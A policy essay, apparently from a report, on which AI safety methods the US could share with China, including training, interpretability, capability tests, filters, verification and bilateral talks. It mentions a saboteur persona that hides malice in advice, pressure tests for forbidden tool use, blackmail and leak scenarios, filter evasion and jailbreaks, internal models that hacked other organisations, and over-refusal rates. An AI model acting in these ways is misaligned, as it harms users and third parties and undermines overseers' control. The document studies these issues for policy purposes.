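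Neither company's method depends on any particular values. Ouyang and colleagues say their model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in general. Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. To collect data on harm, it asked them to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two answers. Anthropic trained its model to avoid the answers they picked, but another developer could reward those answers and make a model harmful. RAND points out that the technique can promote freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

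A rival that received this method would get a better product and more control over what its models say. The giver would become safer only if the rival trained its models against behavior the giver also feared.

### Training on written principles

Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. In 2022 Anthropic published an alternative called constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles and an AI model applies them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the main difference is that an AI, rather than human raters, compares pairs of answers at the ranking step. The paper also says that models trained with this and similar methods are more harmless than models trained on human feedback alone, do better on some reasoning tasks and make up fewer facts.

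At least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, has used the method. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) cites Anthropic's paper and describes using the approach for requests where no program could check the answer. DeepSeek's model judged answers by voting, and the company used the results as feedback to train the same model. DeepSeek reports that this significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations.

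DeepSeek does not say how large that improvement was, but it reports that voting raised the model's average score on a test of judging answers from 87.0 to 89.6. This is fairly direct evidence that a rival gained from a published safety method, though it doesn't show how much of the gain was in safety and how much in general usefulness.

The method does not always make a model more capable. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used a version of it to give three small, publicly available models 11 different personalities. For each personality, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered requests in that character, and the researchers trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. They then trained it on its own conversations and descriptions of itself.

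Giving models different personalities had little or no effect on their scores on common tests of general ability. One personality put the flourishing of humanity first, and another was a saboteur that hid malice in apparently helpful advice. The method worked for both, so a government that shares it can't be sure what kind of model the recipient will make.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. They hope this will eventually provide evidence that a model is safe enough for its intended use, which is hard to get from its answers alone.

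RAND reports that interpretability discoveries have, in a few cases, inspired changes to the basic components of AI models. The new designs were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters a lot to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. But RAND gives no figures for the savings, and a few cases do not show that most interpretability findings would help a rival build more efficient models.

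The risk of giving away capability depends on what researchers share. They can demonstrate a tool on a model that anyone can download without revealing anything about their company's best model. If they publish what they found inside their best model, competitors may learn how that model works.

Helping a rival use the tool on its own best model is harder still. The giver's researchers would need access to the model's parameters, and anyone who copies those has the model. A company is unlikely to grant that access, just as Pakistan would not let American engineers see its warheads. The rival could learn the tool on a public model and then apply it to its own model without help, but the giver would have to rely on the rival's account of the results.

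### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. A rival could use such a test to find dangers in its own models, but RAND warns that the rival could also use a hacking test to train a model to hack.

DeepSeek's report says that reinforcement learning is exceptionally effective when a program can check the answers, as in some mathematics and coding tasks. A hacking test can also be set up this way, so that a model attacks a practice computer and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. A developer who runs the test many times and rewards the model for each success is training it to hack. RAND does not cite a case of anyone doing this with a safety test, but the technique is ordinary.

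A test can help a rival even without such training. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer who wants a dangerous capability can use the test to measure progress toward it. Testers also look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model, to learn the worst it could do. One such method, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions.

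Tests of what a model tends to do are easier to share than tests of what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) has 5,874 scenarios about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves. Each scenario gives the model a task and two tools, a safe one and one that the rules clearly forbid. The safe tool always fails, and increasingly urgent messages press the model to finish the task. The test records whether the model uses the forbidden tool.

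That tool is a stand-in and requires no technical input, so a model could not learn to make a pathogen by using it. A rival could still train its model to behave well in these scenarios without making it safer elsewhere.

The giver could also keep the test questions secret and run the test on the model for the rival. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure systems that keep test data private. But a good result would offer limited reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says performance depends heavily on the examples and wording used, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a model can't do something dangerous.

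### Filters

A filter is a separate program that checks users' requests to a model or the model's answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two examples, Llama Guard from Meta and Granite Guardian from IBM. Both are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe and to identify the kind of risk in unsafe text. A company can then block the request or the answer.

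The filter does not change the main model, so it gives a rival no new ability to write code or design weapons. But a rival that trusts the filter may release a model it would otherwise have held back. A government could also train a filter to block political criticism instead of bomb-making instructions.

The main risk for a developer that shares its filter is that someone will study it to find a way past it. An attacker with a private copy could try thousands of wordings, without the developer noticing, until one got through. The developer can avoid most of this risk by sharing only the general design, or a filter trained for public use, and keeping secret the filter that protects its own service.

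### Verification methods

If the United States and China agreed to limit how much computing power a company could use to train a model, each would want to check that the other was complying. Verification methods are technical ways to check. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification from investigation. An investigator might try to discover what data a model learned from, while a verifier checks a developer's claim that it used a particular set of data.

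A rival would learn little about building better models from a device that confirms how much computing power a company used. It might learn more from visits to install or inspect the device, because inspectors could see which chips a data center has and how its owner guards them. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

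A country that helps develop a verification method might hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods publicly and paying people who find flaws. They also mention proposals for devices that work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor.

Much of this technology is not ready. Methods for checking computing power are at an early stage and would need to resist physical tampering. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification work for some software, but not yet for language models or complex AI agents.

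### Incident reports

An incident report describes something that went wrong with an AI system, so that others can avoid the same failure. Existing public databases rely on news stories and miss incidents that companies keep private. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident, which details a developer should report, and to whom.

The United States might have more to learn from China about incident reporting than to teach it. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system should work.

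A report that explains how someone tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards may tell others how to repeat the trick, perhaps on several companies' models, even if it reveals very little about the model's design. Developers could send a general warning first and add the details after fixing the problem. Until then, other companies would know about the danger but not exactly what to fix.

### Which areas to choose

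In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas of technical cooperation by risk. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor. They assessed global advances in dangerous capabilities separately from a rival's progress in catching up, because a country may worry about either.

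They then judged four areas against these risks and found two of them less challenging:

- Verification is one of the easier areas because researchers can often limit it to confirming claims that both sides already know about.
- Protocols, such as shared safety frameworks and reporting standards, are also easier because they mostly write down existing knowledge and don't require access to anyone's models.
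- Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software, is harder because people can use it for many purposes, including building more capable models.
- Evaluations are harder because they can reveal ways to get more out of a model, and some require secret knowledge or special access to it.

They find safer projects within both of the harder areas and do not say that rivals should avoid either. Software for running tests can be fairly harmless to share even when the test questions are not. The British government's AI safety institute has already released its testing software, Inspect, publicly.

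The ranking is based on judgment rather than measurement, and it may be too optimistic about verification. The methods governments would most want, such as checks on chips in a rival's data centers, are also most likely to expose secrets. Protocols are safer to share, but for the same reason they may add little to what a capable rival already knows.

Karson Elmgren took a more cautious view in a RAND commentary three months earlier. He argued that some safety methods can help a rival by improving capability directly, some by serving another purpose, and some by producing insights that lead to better models later. His examples were feedback training, hacking tests and interpretability. He therefore preferred to discuss nontechnical subjects, such as how to manage risks, run a safety institute, or decide when a model has become too dangerous.

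Bucknall and colleagues would put several of those subjects under protocols, so the two proposals overlap a good deal. They differ mainly on verification. It is technical, but Bucknall and colleagues think it is often safe enough to work on together.

Elmgren considered the objection that China's skilled researchers will soon discover the same methods anyway. He accepted that secrecy may only delay them but thought a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if progress became much faster. If AI tools made research five times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth 30 months of work at the old pace.

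The same speed-up would also make withholding a safety method more dangerous. A rival that received the method six months late would have done 30 months' worth of development without it. Elmgren's argument is therefore strongest for methods that add a lot of capability and little safety.

DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI shows that a Chinese company could apply an American method after reading about it, but not how long the company would have taken to invent the method on its own.

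### Do safety scores just measure capability?

Researchers have tried to measure how closely safety and capability are connected by comparing the test scores of many models. They usually rank the models once by capability and once by safety, and calculate how similar the two rankings are. With no ties, the standard formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's capability rank and safety rank. Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety. Four of them have ranks that differ by one place, so D is 4 and ρ is 0.8. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means there is no consistent relationship, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

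Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this method to dozens of models. They first combined the results of 12 ability tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among models trained for conversation. They then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests, where a higher score always meant safer. The results varied enormously:

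- 0.82 for recognizing everyday moral considerations;
- 0.81 for avoiding common misconceptions;
- 0.79 for giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation;
- −0.28 to −0.43 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards;
- −0.67 for not simply repeating the user's opinion;
- −0.81 to −0.88 for lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking.

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A company could improve its scores on those tests by building a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

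The negative figures for weapons knowledge are unsurprising, because a model that knows more biology also knows more that a terrorist could use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point by noting that OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2, because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design.

Later studies have also found that the overlap between safety and capability depends on the test. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general capability and its safety under pressure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concluded that safety and capability only partly improve together, and that safety training had reduced agents' weaknesses much more than general capability gains would predict.

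How closely a safety test tracks capability can depend as much on how researchers calculate the score as on what the test covers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. The usual score for this test had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16.

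The usual score also had a serious flaw. A program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 out of 1, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models did better at customer service tasks but tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.44) in fictional scenarios that tested whether they would resort to blackmail or leak secrets. But results from a few models can be misleading. The figure of 0.16 for harmless records was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models.

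*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 56 tests and 53 models. It found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. For example, one question in a popular bias test states only that two people often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly, and scores on the test were more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias.

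Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception. They seemed to measure something distinct from capability, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

These studies help in deciding which safety scores to believe, but they don't directly show which methods are safe to share. The correlation of 0.82 between capability and moral knowledge means that more capable models tend to know more about ethics, but teaching a model ethics won't necessarily make it better at programming.

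To find that out, researchers have to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method. The studies of feedback training did this and found large gains in usefulness, while Maiya and colleagues found almost no change in general ability. Matt Sheehan's rough test favors sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. To apply it, officials would need the same kind of evidence and could not rely on a method's reputation as safety research.

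### The closest precedents

Filters are most like the early permissive action link (PAL) because the basic idea is simple, each developer can build its own version, and knowing that a filter exists does not help anyone get past it.

Interpretability resembles later PALs when researchers use it to check a company's most advanced model. It works deep inside the system, so a foreign expert could not help without seeing things the owner wants to keep secret. Verification devices built into chips have the same problem. Hacking tests are separate from the model, but sharing them in detail could help the people the safeguard is meant to stop, which was also a risk with later PALs.

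Incident reports are the closest match to collision warnings because they tell the recipient about a danger without revealing much about the sender's technology. Adding detail makes a report more useful but also reveals more about that technology. Similarly, a government could share a test result by telling a rival that the rival's publicly available model can help make a weapon, without handing over the test questions that showed this.

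Competitors can copy feedback training and written principles from published descriptions without the inventors' help, as they could with Volvo's seat belt. Developers also have a commercial reason to use these two training methods, because they make an AI model more attractive to customers. A seat belt, by contrast, doesn't make a car faster, and most carmakers had little interest in it until governments required it. Both training methods were public by 2022, so the American government can no longer decide whether China gets them.

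## Channels, trust and adoption for AI safety methods

A safety method that adds nothing to a rival's capability is still useless until the rival's developers hear about it, trust it and spend time on it.

### The "permissive action link for AI"

Jason Matheny called for a permissive action link (PAL) for AI in 2020. He was then head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Jeffrey Ding reports that the commission's 2021 proposal on autonomous weapons raised the idea of sharing with Russia and China safeguards against unauthorized use.

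A safeguard for AI weapons could be fairly close to the original permissive action link (PAL). An armed drone could be built to fire only after receiving a code, and to erase its own software if somebody tampered with it. China could build its own version after hearing the general idea, and the United States would be safer if hackers or a rebellious officer could not take over a Chinese drone.

The comparison works less well for language models, because a lock only controls who can use a system, and a model can do harm even when authorized people are running it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organizations' sites, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. A lock against outsiders would not have helped,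 because the companies' own staff were running the models.

A lock is also of little use on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own computer and train it to ignore its safeguards. Open-weight models are central to China's AI strategy, so a PAL for AI would leave out many of the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their technology. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

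Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan writes that they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after the summit. But Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they had signed nothing on AI in Beijing.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held it under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). President Xi then visited Washington, where he called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

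After the visit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold another round in November, but did not promise to share any safety method.

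US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could give Chinese developers testing practices they could use.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports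 a broader agreement on guardrails, but human involvement is the only guardrail Bessent described in detail.

This is a promise about how each country will use its weapons, and it would be hard for the other to check. It also does not give either side a new way to make an AI system safer. The reports from Shenzhen do not describe any exchange of testing methods, so as far as the public could tell, Bessent's expectation had not yet been met.

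### What the incident channel still needs

An incident channel is the easiest part of the agreement to implement, because a warning reveals much less than a testing method. But as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

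When the American military began sending collision warnings in 2010, it had a precise rule for when two satellites were too close, but China often didn't answer. The AI channel also needs a rule for what to report, and it will be harder to write. For example, the governments would have to decide whether to report a model that escapes from a test but does no damage, or only one that breaks into somebody else's computers.

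The two governments also depend on their companies for information. American officials cannot warn Beijing about an escaped American model if its developer has not told them. The developer might wait because it was still investigating or because its lawyers feared a lawsuit, and the model could spread to other networks in the meantime. Each country's internal reporting rules may therefore affect the channel's usefulness as much as the connection between the two capitals does.

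In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency. This would let officials learn whom to call and whether the other side answers. They could practice on minor incidents, when a slow reply would do little harm.

Treasury and commerce officials can arrange a meeting on testing methods, but they probably can't explain why a test failed to detect that a model was hiding an ability. Engineers would have to do that, and Ding's nuclear cases suggest that engineers share complex safeguards more easily when they have worked together before. The Center for American Progress proposes regular meetings of officials, scientists, companies and nonprofit safety groups. These would be a better start than another meeting between presidents, provided the same engineers attended each time.

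### What the law allows

American law restricts the sharing of AI safety research less than it restricted the sharing of nuclear locks. The Atomic Energy Act makes weapon designs secret by default, whereas export rules generally don't apply to information that its owner has published without restrictions. A company can therefore post a safety method online where Chinese developers can read it.

Sharing safety methods privately is more complicated than publishing them. The United States requires a license for many exports to organizations on its Entity List, including unpublished technical information that a company could otherwise send to China without one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, to the list. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists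 on AI safety in 2024. American researchers can still publish work that both organizations can read, but they need to be careful about explaining unpublished details in person.

The US government can also restrict access to finished models. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and took them off the market for weeks. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to test such a model might therefore need permission from both the US government and the developer.

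Controls on chips are much stricter than those on research. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. That week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. These rules don't forbid sharing safety research, but they may reduce its use. Thorough tests take computing power, and a developer with few chips may prefer to use it to train a better model.

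### Each side's suspicions

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post setting two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. Many observers took them as the government's own. The first was to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was for the United States to show that its rules worked on American companies before asking China to restrict its models. The post also criticized Anthropic.

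The suspicion behind the first condition is reasonable. The United States openly tries to slow China's progress by restricting its chips, so Chinese officials can easily see a proposal to restrict dangerous models as another way of doing it. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), so these officials might understandably doubt that his main interest is safety.

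The second condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Center for American Progress notes that American states are already investigating OpenAI over the July hacking, and that Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028. But the federal government was still keeping secret its rules for releasing such models, so they would do little to convince a suspicious foreign government.

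American officials also distrust Chinese companies, which they accuse of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers to copy its abilities. A company willing to do this might also use conversations about safety to find out how American models work. Bessent said the United States needed to keep its lead because this was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

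Chips make the problem worse because a buyer cannot easily inspect them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, contained back doors. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. But some members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location, so the regulator had some basis for suspecting that Washington might want hidden controls.

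Pakistan feared that American weapon locks might contain an off switch. A chip that reports how a Chinese company is using it could help verify an agreement on dangerous AI, but China would have to believe that the chip could not do anything else. Chinese engineers are more likely to accept a device they have helped design, or software they can read and build themselves.

### Four views on sharing

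Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each of the two governments would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and they would share some warnings and methods. He doesn't expect them to sign binding agreements soon. He particularly wants them to discuss how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. If the details were too sensitive, they could discuss their general approach to testing.

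Sheehan also thinks American officials could learn from China's experience registering and testing models, without copying its censorship. This would make the exchange less one-sided.

His proposal does not require either side to trust the other's promises. American experts could learn from detailed conversations whether their Chinese counterparts understood a danger and had worked on it. They would still not know whether a Chinese developer had used the right test on its newest model, especially if the developer's engineers did not take part in the conversations. But knowing that their counterparts understand a danger is better than assuming they have ignored it.

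Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety work in exchange for more chips, because he doubts that China would take the work seriously if it agreed reluctantly. Holding the first session within the trade talks makes such a deal harder to avoid. If negotiators disagree over tariffs or chips, they may also put off safety discussions that both sides need.

The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both governments to declare that research on aligning and controlling AI is a public good and should be published. It would consider sharing some of this research even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese models might become less likely to escape human control. Chinese companies could also build the methods into open-weight models that people use in other countries.

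This argument works well for research that helps developers notice or contain a misbehaving model, but less well for alignment research in general. Feedback training made models far more useful to customers, although the think tank says better alignment is not a long-term competitive advantage. Its plan would need someone to decide which research adds too much capability.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du favor narrow cooperation. They worry that failures could spread through software both countries use. That is a good reason to begin with warnings about incidents, which each government would want however much it disliked the other. A narrow agreement could also survive disputes over chips more easily than a broader one, but it would do less to prevent the first failure.

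Opponents of sharing think the greater danger is that China will catch up. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Bessent took this view of the danger in June, although he later supported a limited exchange. If Chinese AI systems became more reliable, China's companies could sell more of them and its army might use them more widely. Karson Elmgren's point about speed also applies, since a short delay could matter a great deal if AI research accelerates.

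Sheehan's example of a worthwhile method, one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, helps show where the two camps disagree. Let A be the harm that the United States expects from Chinese AI accidents, and K the harm it would suffer if Chinese models became twice as capable. If harm rises in proportion to capability, sharing the method is worthwhile when:

0.25 × A > 0.02 × K

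The two sides are equal when K is 12.5 times A. Someone who thinks a doubling of Chinese capability would be ten times as harmful as the accidents should still share the method, but someone who thinks it would be 15 times as harmful should not. For a method that added 10 percent to capability, the break-even ratio would be only 2.5. People with different fears about China could therefore agree about sharing the first method but disagree about sharing the second.

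Real methods don't come with such neat numbers, and the calculation assumes that Chinese developers would use the method and could not soon invent it themselves. It also leaves out any extra risks they might take because they felt safer. Still, it shows why a general argument for or against "sharing AI safety" doesn't much help an official decide whether to share a particular method.

### Sharing between companies

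American AI companies compete with each other but already share some safety work. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Like chemical makers after Bhopal, they have a reason to help each other, but each company can also free ride on the others' efforts.

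Companies also give away tools. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that uses one AI model to question another and look for signs of deception or other bad behavior. Any developer can download it and run it on their own models without showing Anthropic the results.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests but did not share the models' parameters. The tester only needed to send questions and read the answers, so neither company had to reveal how it had built its model.

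The results, published that August, were useful because the companies had worried about different things. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks.

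OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests during a commercial dispute. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing access for safety tests. This is encouraging for cooperation between rivals, but both companies are in San Francisco, under the same laws, and researchers often move between them. An American and a Chinese company would find it much harder to arrange the same tests, although either can already test the other's open-weight models without asking.

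### Adoption without a mandate

Developers readily adopt free safety methods that also improve their products, as DeepSeek did with training on written principles. Tests for dangerous abilities are less attractive because they take time, change nothing at best, and can delay a release if the result is bad.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism or large cyberattacks. Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Zhipu in China did not. All seven could read the published research on such tests, so access to the methods was not enough to ensure their adoption in either country.

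DeepSeek and Zhipu received failing grades overall, but the institute noted that its scoring suited Chinese companies poorly because it gave credit for publishing safety policies. That is less common in China, where companies also rely more on government regulation. A Chinese company could have run tests without announcing them. Voluntary commitments are also a poor guide to what companies do, since DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed safety commitments in December 2024.

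Tests of finished models give more direct evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The department also runs the export controls on China, so it is not neutral, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. Both this test and the index are from 2025, and developers may have changed their practices since.

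As an invented example of partial adoption, suppose seven developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a free test would halve it. If three use the test, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.14 to 0.11, or about 21 percent. If all seven use it, the number falls by half. The benefit from the first three would be larger if they had the most capable models and therefore caused most of the danger.

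China already requires many developers to register and test their models. Sheehan writes that its early rules focused on controlling online information, and that regulators have since added labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for AI agents. Chinese companies therefore have experience building safety measures the government demands. Beijing could add a test for dangerous biological knowledge to this system much more easily than an American official could persuade each company to adopt it.

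After the July hacking incidents, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic paused the training of new models, strengthened their internal safeguards and then largely resumed training. They did this without waiting for a law, but only after something had gone wrong, and their competitors were free to do less.

The United States has since created what the Center for American Progress describes as a secret licensing system in all but name for advanced models. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American companies face restrictions that Chinese competitors selling to the same customers do not. Washington could require the same tests of both, as it requires imported cars to have seat belts. However, it cannot stop an open-weight model at the border as it can a car, because anyone can copy the model once it is online. Chinese regulators could require the tests before a developer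 releases a model.
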